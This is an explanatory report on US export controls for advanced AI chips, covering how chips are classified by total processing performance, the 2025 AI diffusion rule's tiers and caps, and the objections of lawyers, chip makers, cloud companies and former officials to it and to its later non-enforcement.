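# Practitioners' critiques of AI chip export controls, cloud customer checks and chip location tracking

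## How do AI chip export controls work, and who has to carry them out?

AI chip export controls are US rules on who outside the United States may buy, receive or use the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They are the main working example of compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring access to computing power. BIS does only part of the daily work. A manufacturer's compliance staff decide how to classify a server, a bank decides whether to finance its sale, and a data center operator decides which customers may use it. These people are the practitioners of export control, along with the lawyers who advise them and the officials who have written or enforced the rules. Many of them criticize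 the controls, as well as two newer measures, customer checks by cloud companies and technical checks of a chip's location.

### Why chips

Chips attracted policymakers because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Anyone who has a trained AI model can copy it in minutes, but chips have to be shipped, with an invoice and a delivery address. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, recommended export controls on China. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also argued for them. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the group had found a "chokepoint" in the semiconductor supply chain. McGuire and several of the Georgetown researchers then joined the Biden administration and helped turn the idea into rules.

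The administration had two aims. One was to limit military uses of AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve weapons design, targeting and battlefield decisions. The other aim was to preserve a national lead. Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors. This second aim calls for broader rules, because a rule against military use could in principle still let a Chinese hospital buy the chips.

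### Classifying a chip

An exporter finds out whether a sale needs a license by answering four questions under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it.

Export controls classify items by a code called the Export Control Classification Number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Equipment that already had a code for another reason, such as encryption, carries the suffix ".z" if it matches the performance of those chips or computers.

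Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). BIS adopted this measure in 2023, after companies pointed out that the 2022 text allowed several ways of doing the sum. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (a multiplication followed by an addition) that the chip can in theory perform each second, in trillions, added up over all its processing units. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally matches the speed on the maker's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. Nvidia's H100, the company's most powerful chip when the controls began, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

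1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

That speed is for "dense" calculations. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but that figure does not count. The H100 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same.

The top tier, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many smaller chips. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers weaker data center chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, so a server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 127,000.

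### Destination, recipient and use

BIS sorts countries into groups. The ones that matter most for AI chips are D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). China is in D:5. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send 3A090 chips to any country in these groups, unless it is also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners.

An exporter also needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer takes delivery. For example, a sale to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt needs a license. BIS introduced this rule in 2023 after public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad.

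To answer the third question, the exporter checks BIS's lists of restricted parties. The most important is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that may receive US items only under license. BIS traditionally applied the list only to the names and addresses on it. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. The change added tens of thousands of firms on one day's notice, according to Timura and Toussaint (2026) in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended the change for a year.

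Exporters need a license for some uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or for a military intelligence service, even when the item would not otherwise require one. In these cases, the exporter's liability depends on "knowledge", which the EAR defines broadly. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that since 1996 the definition has included "reason to know" and awareness of a high probability, as well as certainty. A red flag is a warning sign that obliges the exporter to inquire further, such as a buyer that will not identify its parent company or a data center without enough electricity for the servers it has ordered. An exporter that ships despite a red flag risks being found to have had knowledge. BIS does not need to prove knowledge when a controlled chip goes to a forbidden country or to a company on the Entity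 List.

These questions also apply to some goods made outside the United States. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, but suppliers kept selling to it, arguing that their goods did not ship from the United States. In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over foreign-made items that depend on American technology or software. The rule now has more than a dozen versions. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million because two German subsidiaries had used US-derived equipment to produce sensors and software for Huawei or its affiliates without a license.

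The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews each license application under a stated policy, so a license requirement is not quite a ban. The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for most D:1 and D:4 countries and a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and companies headquartered there. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, when they are exported from the United States to China or Macau. BIS would review these exports case by case if the exporter certified, among other things, that American customers would face no delay and that an independent US laboratory would test each shipment. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance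 of receiving an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore.

### One sale, from designer to data center

Suppose a data center in Malaysia orders several hundred servers with Nvidia chips. Nvidia is the first to classify them under the export rules, because its engineers know the chips' speed and area.

A contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the chip. The foreign direct product rule brings the chip under the EAR even if it never enters the United States. Since January 2025 the factory has also had to follow the foundry due diligence rule, under which BIS presumes that certain advanced chips belong in the top tier unless the factory or packager can show otherwise. BIS tightened its scrutiny of factories after news in October 2024 that TSMC might have unwittingly made chips for Huawei. The presumption is correct for an Nvidia data center chip. It matters when an unfamiliar designer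 says its chip is weaker than it looks, and the rule includes a vetting form and reporting duties for such customers. The same presumption applies to the packaging company, which mounts the bare chip in its housing and tests it.

Next a server maker builds the chips into computers. A computer counts as 4A090.a if any chip inside it meets the top-tier limit, so the server is controlled as the chip is. Like any other seller, the server maker must screen its customer.

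Whoever exports the servers, often a distributor, handles most of the paperwork. The exporter checks the Entity List, traces the buyer's ultimate parent, resolves any red flags and applies for a license. Exports to Malaysia have required a license since November 2026, except those to qualifying recipients with US headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The exporter must also print the classification on the commercial invoice so the next owner knows what it has bought. BIS extended that duty to AI chips in 2023, partly because foreign companies had asked for more such labeling. If the servers leave from the United States, the exporter reports the shipment through the Automated Export System.

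Freight forwarders and banks also have duties under General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from transporting, storing, financing or servicing an item if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

The data center operator also has obligations after delivery. Moving the servers to a new owner or use inside Malaysia is an "in-country transfer", sending them to another country is a "reexport", and each may need a license. Suppliers will want to know who rents the machines, and since the remote access rule of November 2026, a large enough rental to Chinese-headquartered customers can itself require a license. Although the designer is best placed to classify the chip, it is the least able to see who is using it three owners later, which leaves room for diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold item to a forbidden user, use or place.

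### The rules since 2022

BIS released the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. Officials had privately told Nvidia in August that its A100 and H100 chips would need licenses. Nvidia responded by making modified versions for China, the A800 and H800, which complied with the rules until BIS changed them a year later.

The 2022 rule was an interim final rule, so it bound companies before the public could comment. Practitioners commented afterwards, in 43 submissions. One wrote that only a small group of specialists could understand the text, and that smaller firms would either miss the rule or refuse lawful sales out of caution. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied this but simplified the chip thresholds anyway. It also dropped a catch-all clause that covered anything else on its control list with equivalent performance. In its place, BIS used ".z" codes, the kind of specific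 listing that commenters had requested. It conceded less on timing, replying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. The October 2023 text was clearer, but it also widened the controls.

The main dates are these:

- October 2022: BIS restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS introduces TPP thresholds, adds more countries and applies the controls by location of headquarters.
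- January 2025: BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system with country caps, and the foundry due diligence rule.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule and publishes new red flags.
- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips to China.
- May 2026: BIS confirms that the 2023 headquarters test still applies, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports.
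- November 2026: BIS issues the remote access rule, adds license requirements for five countries and formally removes most of the diffusion rule.

### The practitioners and who pays them

Exporters, banks and data center operators pay trade lawyers to classify products, draft license applications, design compliance programs and defend them in investigations. Much of what these lawyers publish is client alerts, which both explain a new rule and advertise the firm. Some also advise on lobbying. In January 2026, Timura and Toussaint, of the firm Gibson Dunn, told exporters that the departure of veteran BIS staff was disruptive but gave them a rare opportunity to argue for simpler controls.

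Former officials drafted the rules, negotiated thresholds with the Defense, Energy and State Departments, and pressed allies to follow. Under President Biden, Alan Estevez ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and Thea Kendler oversaw its licensing. Kendler told The Wire China that deciding what to control was "a fraught process" because the information kept changing. After leaving office, many of these officials work for think tanks, law firms or consultancies. They disagree with one another. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, called holding China back "a fool's errand", while Liza Tobin, a former National Security Council official now at the advisory firm Garnaut Global, attacked the 2025 decision to let Nvidia resume some chip sales there. Other parts of the government sometimes write BIS's rules. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence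 Technology* (2026), published by the bureau, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November 2026 rule.

At chip firms such as Nvidia, AMD and TSMC, engineers design products around the export thresholds, compliance staff screen orders, and executives lobby. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied President Trump directly. These firms have a lot of revenue at stake. China supplied 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022 and 13 percent in 2024, although the dollar amount nearly tripled.

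Cloud firms, from Amazon and Microsoft down to small data center operators, buy chips and rent out their computing power, sometimes to Chinese companies that could not import the same chips. The cloud firms' staff verify customers, allocate machines and watch for abuse. Morgan Lewis lawyers sum up the industry's discomfort with its new duties: "Data centers are not the police, nor are they even financial institutions."

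BIS's enforcement agents and federal prosecutors at the Department of Justice enforce the controls. The agents detain cargo at ports, serve subpoenas and visit buyers abroad to check that goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The prosecutors take the criminal cases, those with evidence of willful or knowing misconduct, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Taxpayers fund both, so neither loses money when a chip sale falls through. But agents mostly work on suspicious transactions and see much less of the lawful trade, which may affect their sense of how common diversion is.

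## Why did practitioners object to the AI diffusion rule?

BIS issued the AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule extended the license requirement for top-tier AI chips to the whole world and capped how many of them most countries could buy. Chip makers and trade associations attacked it the same day, and the cloud company Oracle had been attacking a draft since December. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so the critics' forecasts about foreign buyers were never tested. Readers can still check the critics' complaints about the rule's text against the text itself.

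### How the rule worked

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which practitioners called Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. Compliance officers would still have checked an order's destination and where the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered, but against this new list.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) lists the partners as Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Chips could go there without a license if the buyer's parent also came from Tier 1, so a Swiss company's data center in Frankfurt did not qualify. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and sales there stayed all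 but impossible. Tier 2 was everywhere else, from Poland and Singapore to Yemen. An exporter had four ways to send chips to a Tier 2 country:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Buyers from outside Tier 3 | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (about 1,700 H100s) |
| Ordinary license | Buyers from outside Tier 3 | 790 million TPP per country through 2027, shared by all buyers (about 49,900 H100s) |
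| National validated end user | Data center companies from outside Tier 3 | About 320,000 H100s per company in each approved country by the end of 2027 |
| Universal validated end user | Data center companies from Tier 1 | 7 percent of the company's controlled chips in any one Tier 2 country |

The rule stated its limits in TPP, and analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis converted them into chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, divided each limit by the H100's TPP of 15,831:

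26,900,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 1,700

790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 49,900

A Polish bank, for example, could have bought 212 servers with eight H100s each in a calendar year without a license. The seller would have had to notify BIS, and the exception did not cover sales through distributors. A Polish data center company that wanted 1,000 such servers would have needed a license, and its order would have used up 16 percent of Poland's three-year cap. BIS would have presumed approval of license applications until a country reached its cap and refused them after that. A government could have doubled its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

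The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected operators of large data centers to avoid the cap by becoming validated end users, companies that it vets once and then lets import chips without a license for each shipment. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds. A universal validated end user could build almost anywhere outside Tier 3, but it had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in Tier 1 countries. If it was American, it also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States. A national validated end user needed separate approval for each country, and its allowance rose in steps from about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

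Applicants for either status had to meet 19 requirements, and four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) reviewed each application. The requirements covered staff vetting, secure shipping, reports on installed chips and independence from key Chinese-made equipment. Operators also had to comply with FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data.

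The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. Exporters would have needed a license to send a closed model's weights abroad if the model was trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. BIS exempted models with public weights and closed models less powerful than the best public one. Companies from Tier 1 could still run their own closed models anywhere outside Tier 3.

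### The case for a worldwide rule

Chinese companies could still get around the earlier controls by obtaining chips smuggled from countries where buyers needed no license or by using chips that stayed abroad. The main worry was Malaysia, where data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025). ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity.

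Several researchers thought the rule was reasonable. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion from January 2025, featured Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND, RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich, and Chris Miller, who wrote the book *Chip War*. Goodrich recounted reports that Nvidia had inspected a data center once and found it in order, and that the operators then packed up the chips and shipped them out. Goodrich argued that BIS could not catch this because it had no record of how many chips were in which data centers. In 2023 the government had asked industry about building controls into the chips and got a lukewarm response. Without such controls, Goodrich saw no way to keep track of the chips except a licensing scheme like this one.

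Heim added that a government can supervise a data center operator more easily than a shipment of chips. A validated end user would have to account for its chips twice a year, admit inspectors and check its customers. Heim conceded that the rule did not by itself stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. Harithas read the caps as an admission that BIS could not police every data center and so would limit the number of chips in circulation to leave fewer for China.

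Alan Estevez, who was still running BIS, defended the rule in more general terms the day after its publication, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The CSIS transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, shows that he expected to keep China from using American technology to build advanced models, but not to stop it from building them altogether. He said the new rule was about who used data centers around the world and whether thieves could copy model weights from them. He thought it left ordinary business alone, because a bank building its own server farm would not need a license and only a few companies built on a global scale.

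Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the government to keep the rule and tighten it. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that smugglers used shell companies in third countries and that a worldwide license requirement would expose them. The comment cited a directly relevant case in Singapore, where prosecutors were pursuing a $390 million case over servers with Nvidia chips. But it also cited 53,000 chips, worth $12 million, that went to China through a South Korean company. That is about $226 per chip, far too little for AI processors. It also mentioned processors hidden in a smuggler's fake baby bump, but those were ordinary Intel chips.

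Anthropic also expected data centers to move abroad if foreign governments offered enough money and electricity, much as the US share of chip manufacturing had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. The United States could then depend on foreign data centers within three to five years. Patel and colleagues' own figures make this less pressing, because they expected all the major US cloud companies to stay well above the 50 and 75 percent floors for the next few years. The floors would have changed little for these companies at first, which also weakens the claim that the rule would cripple them.

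### Haste and secrecy

Critics objected first to how BIS had made the rule. The National Foreign Trade Council and five other trade associations wrote to President Biden on the day the rule was published (NFTC, *Export Controls Rulemaking*, 2025). They complained that BIS had not published a proposal or consulted industry and academia, and that it was leaving any mistakes for the next administration to fix. John Neuffer, who led the Semiconductor Industry Association, one of the five, made the same complaint in *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025). Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle said in a company statement that the rule was a regulatory morass of more than 200 pages, "drafted in secret."

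The associations were right that BIS had skipped the proposal stage, as it does whenever it issues an interim final rule. But "in secret" goes too far, because the associations had known of the plan since December. On December 19, Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, published *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), a detailed attack on the draft that listed the countries it would favor. Estevez said at CSIS that he talked to the affected companies all the time, though that is not the same as showing them a text and asking for data.

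The letter also referred to rules with "immediate effect". The diffusion rule took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed the delay so that companies could study the rule and comment on it, according to the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It received 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). But the deadline for comments was also May 15, so BIS left itself no time to act on late ones before companies had to comply. According to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS was also counting exports toward the country caps from January 1, 12 days before anyone could read the final text.

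When a reporter asked Estevez about the rush, he said that new officials can lose months learning how to issue a rule, and that this rule gave them 120 days to make changes. That is a fair reason to finish the work in January, but it does not explain why BIS had not published a proposal the year before.

### Caps, definitions and paperwork

The most specific objections came from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn nearly all of the US chip industry's revenue. It sent its comments on April 15, a month early, because the comment deadline was also the compliance deadline. Readers can confirm several of its points from the regulations alone.

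One problem was the term "ultimate consignee". Elsewhere in the EAR it means the party abroad that receives the goods, but for the small-order exception BIS defined it as the recipient's ultimate parent company. An exporter shipping to two subsidiaries of an Indian group would have had two ultimate consignees on its license paperwork but only one when counting shipments against the group's yearly allowance. Repairs were another problem. The rule let companies send chips without a license for development, production or storage, but the EAR classes repair and refurbishment as "use". A factory could therefore have received chips under this exception to finish making them, but not to repair them.

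The association also objected to the ban on distributors. BIS wanted to be sure the exporter knew the real buyer. But AI servers need so much power, cooling and networking that the manufacturer usually has to know where they will run, even if a distributor handles the sale. The association therefore expected BIS to spend its time on licenses for low-risk orders.

The association's criticisms of the caps were less reliable. It warned that one large cloud company could use up a whole country's allotment, but this was true only of a company without validated status, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not count validated end users' chips toward the cap. It also warned that companies would apply early and request too much to block competitors. BIS had partly anticipated this by requiring a purchase order or contract for the actual quantity. The association also gave a hypothetical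 example in which chips with 0.9 million TPP used up 2.7 million TPP of allowances as they moved between factories in different countries. It blamed this on the foundry due diligence rule, which BIS issued the same week. The association probably exaggerated here, because the manufacturing exception would have covered many of these movements and BIS's guidance describes counting only what it approved under a license.

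A stronger objection was that the caps ignored differences in countries' size and improvements in chips. Luxembourg had the same cap as India. As chips improved, each cap would allow fewer of them. Harithas calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s. The small-order exception would shrink to fewer than 500 GB300s. The chip makers thought this exception too small, while Anthropic thought it too large because a smuggler could place a $40 million order without review. Patel and colleagues shared Anthropic's concern but noted that even small orders would now leave a paper trail.

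People who knew the licensing system well disagreed on whether the rule would mean more work. The association expected more, at a time when the government was cutting staff. Heim thought the total might fall. Microsoft had needed a license for every shipment to the United Arab Emirates, and a single approval as a universal validated end user would have replaced these. The rule would also have freed small buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia from a license requirement they already faced. But it would have added licensing work for countries such as Malaysia, India and Poland, where most buyers had needed no license. BIS never processed a year of applications under the rule, so nobody knows which effect would have been larger.

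### Did the rule cover too much?

Oracle objected that the rule was too broad. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) accepted that the United States should control chips for weapons design and for the most advanced models, but said that most AI chips abroad ran ordinary services such as fraud detection, medical software and customer databases. Glueck wanted the government to find out who controlled and used the very large data centers, which draw too much power to hide, and leave the rest alone. Glueck particularly objected to the requirement to meet FedRAMP High, a standard written for US government data. Oracle had been through the process, which Glueck called "not for the faint of heart", and few commercial data centers abroad had any other reason to meet the standard.

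This proposal would have addressed the training of advanced models in plain sight, but it would have done less about smuggling. Glueck dismissed that concern, arguing that US cloud companies watch their own chips closely. That may well be true, but the vanishing data center Goodrich described and the shell companies Anthropic described involved other buyers, and smugglers can combine many small orders after delivery.

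Glueck also claimed, without giving a calculation, that the rule would shrink the global market for US chip makers by 80 percent. Harithas's figures make this very hard to believe, because the United States and its Tier 1 partners had more than 75 percent of the world's AI data center capacity, and sales there would have continued almost freely. Some of Glueck's other points were about the draft. For example, Glueck treated the small-order exception as a quota for each country, but the final rule gave the allowance to each buyer. Glueck also expected companies to have 60 days to comply, but BIS gave them 120.

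Nvidia said that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. The most powerful gaming chips met the technical definition of a controlled chip, but BIS exempted sales of them to Tier 2 countries and did not require notice. Heim said that a gamer in India or Saudi Arabia had nothing to worry about. Nvidia's compliance staff would still have had to establish that the exception applied, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to simplify the exception.

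The control on model weights had an odder gap. A company that could not export its model under the rule could publish the weights for anyone to download, including in China, and the control would no longer apply. Glueck thought this made the control absurd. BIS exempted public models because nobody can recall a file already on the internet. But the exemption rewarded publication, and Harithas expected Tier 2 countries to turn to open models as a result, which would benefit China, a leading producer of them. A US company would have had to give away its most valuable product to use the exemption, so firms like OpenAI had less incentive to publish than governments and researchers did.

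### Friends in the second tier

In February 2025, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) asked the new government to drop the caps and stop treating friendly countries as second-class. It named Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Semiconductor Industry Association counted more than twenty NATO allies in Tier 2, but the correct number was 19 of the alliance's 32 members, still a majority. Poland and Switzerland had been on the favored list in the draft that Glueck saw, so BIS or another part of the government had removed them within a few weeks.

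The rule's stated test was whether a government had taken measures to prevent diversion and whether its companies would use AI in ways that served common interests. Harithas inferred that Washington wanted partners with export controls like its own, and that a loyal ally with weak enforcement could fail the test. That may explain the list, but it did not make the list easier to defend in Poland. The association asked why BIS had not used the EAR's existing country groups, which exporters knew and which also reflected security risks.

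Goodrich pointed out that under the rule every country could still build a machine as large as the fastest US supercomputer for nuclear weapons research, which had 44,000 GPUs. People in Tier 2 countries could also go on using American AI services over the internet. But Microsoft objected that customers planning years ahead wanted to be confident that they could keep buying. Harithas argued that few Tier 2 countries were likely to lead in AI, but that telling them they were not allowed to try would cause resentment anyway. Even Anthropic suggested letting countries with good data center security move between tiers, and letting Tier 2 governments earn more chips by signing agreements against smuggling.

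### How far did objections follow interests?

Nvidia had the simplest reason to object, since the rule would have limited its sales abroad, even to customers who had done nothing wrong. It sold more chips abroad than at home, and it had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle, according to Fortune (2025). Patel did not think Nvidia could sell the same chips elsewhere, because Western countries were short of data centers to put them in.

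Cloud companies' positions on the rule depended on their size and where they had planned to build. As a universal validated end user, a US company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than the cap for all of Malaysia's ordinary buyers. A company with 100,000 chips could have put only 7,000 there. Oracle objected most angrily, because its announced $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken it over its 7 percent limit and ByteDance was one of its top customers. Microsoft, which had far more capacity at home, wanted to keep the security standards and the rules on who could use AI services. It could meet those standards more easily than most of its competitors could.

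Patel and colleagues called the result "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and the Semiconductor Industry Association said that BIS seemed to be creating a global oligopoly. The large companies would have gained an advantage over smaller ones. But Microsoft lobbied against the rule and, after it was published, kept asking for the caps to be removed, which makes regulatory capture a less likely explanation.

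Supporters had interests too. Anthropic sells no chips but needs a great deal of computing power, which its comment described as scarce. It also competes with the Chinese developers whose access the rule would have reduced. Keeping more chips in the United States could have helped it in both respects. Trade lawyers had little to lose from complexity, and Estevez joked at CSIS that 250-page rules were building big houses for them. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) told clients to start preparing, because the rule came from a broad interagency process and the concerns behind it would also motivate Trump officials. Clients who followed this advice paid to prepare for obligations that never applied.

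Goodrich suggested allowing for companies' self-interest by checking what they told their shareholders. In the past, some had publicly called a control catastrophic and then told investors it would have no effect. No company had warned its investors about the diffusion rule when the podcast was recorded, although the rule was only days old. Heim suspected that the coming change of government had also made companies bolder, since they now had a chance of killing the rule. These points are reasons to doubt the size of the predicted losses, but they don't affect the objection that "ultimate consignee" had two meanings.

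### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Nearly every industry critic predicted that the rule would send customers to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft called the rule a gift to China's AI sector and recalled how Chinese companies had spread their 5G equipment around the world. The Semiconductor Industry Association noted that Huawei had opened a data center in Egypt and that Alibaba was marketing its AI models overseas. Glueck argued that AI work can be divided among many chips, so a buyer who cannot get the best ones can use a larger number of weaker ones, and that the Chinese government would subsidize the price.

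The problem with this argument in early 2025 was China's limited supply of AI chips. According to figures Harithas collected, Huawei's 910B chip performed 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's newest chips, so a buyer would have needed about six to eight times as many Huawei chips. SemiAnalysis expected China to make 1.8 million of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American companies were due to install 14.3 million faster processors in the United States alone. Chinese companies wanted Huawei's output for themselves. Goodrich knew of no data center outside China running on Chinese-made chips at a scale equivalent to 10,000 or more H100s. Customers would also have had to rewrite software built for Nvidia's CUDA platform.

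Goodrich thought a buyer who wanted to avoid the paperwork would more likely choose Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the rule did not restrict. In that case, the business would have stayed with an American company.

The forecast was more convincing over a longer period. Harithas did not expect Tier 2 countries to switch to Huawei at once, but feared they would slowly reduce their dependence on the United States, perhaps by building a modest AI industry of their own. Heim, who supported the rule's general approach, thought the most likely way for it to fail was that officials would assume China's weakness would last. He wanted the government to keep measuring Chinese exports and adjust the limits if they grew. The rule included a three-year plan for the caps but no automatic adjustment for Chinese exports.

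Some critics said the rule was doing harm before anyone had to comply with it. Nvidia claimed in January that it was already undercutting US interests, and Microsoft reported in February that customers were worried, but neither named a lost sale. Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centers in Poland, one of the countries it described as losing confidence.

The Trump administration accepted the critics' view of the market. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, 2025). The critics had forecast that the caps would drive buyers from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Sales since May 2025 cannot show whether they were right, because the caps never limited a purchase.

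## What legal confusion followed the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule?

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. But the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of binding federal rules, until November 19, 2026. For those 18 months, exporters had to choose between following the published rule and relying on a press release that said it would not be enforced.

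In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said it expected the rule to stifle American innovation, burden companies with new requirements and damage relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. For these reasons, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS, had told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Industry had made most of these objections in January.

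The Nextgov news report *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) treated the rescission as complete. Trade lawyers read the announcement more carefully. Reed Smith (2025) described an "intent to rescind" and told clients to expect a formal notice. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS had given no timeline for a replacement. BIS had added to the confusion by publishing two versions of the press release, writing in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one.

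Both law firms also wrote, mistakenly, that the rule had been due to take effect on May 15. It had taken effect on January 13, and only the main compliance date was in May. The difference mattered because a rule already in effect stays in the regulations until the agency issues another rule to remove it.

### Which text should an exporter follow?

An American company selling 3,000 H100s to a Polish data center operator would have needed no license in 2024. By June 2025, the same sale would have required one under the published rule, because it was too large for the small-order exception. But BIS had announced in a press release that it would not enforce that requirement.

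A later official could still enforce the diffusion rule against the exporter. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, as the law firm Pillsbury reminded clients. It could therefore act on a June 2025 sale until June 2030, after President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A new under secretary could withdraw Kessler's instruction not to enforce the rule without changing the regulations. Pillsbury thought companies could arguably defend themselves by saying they had relied on BIS's own announcement. But the firm also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10, which could extend the risk to banks and service companies.

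Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* reports that Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce Department official, would advise a client to comply with the rules as published. She told a June 2025 meeting of BIS's Regulations and Procedures Technical Advisory Committee, through which industry advises the agency, that she did not want to have to explain years later that "there was something on the website" excusing a company from a published rule. She noted that BIS's leaders wanted more enforcement and higher penalties, and had considered a longer statute of limitations for some violations.

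A company that followed this cautious advice would have applied for licenses that BIS did not intend to require, and might have lost sales to competitors that trusted the press release. The risk it guarded against was probably small, since a prosecutor would have trouble persuading a jury to punish a company for believing the regulator. But Laird mostly advised smaller companies, which are less able to survive a long investigation.

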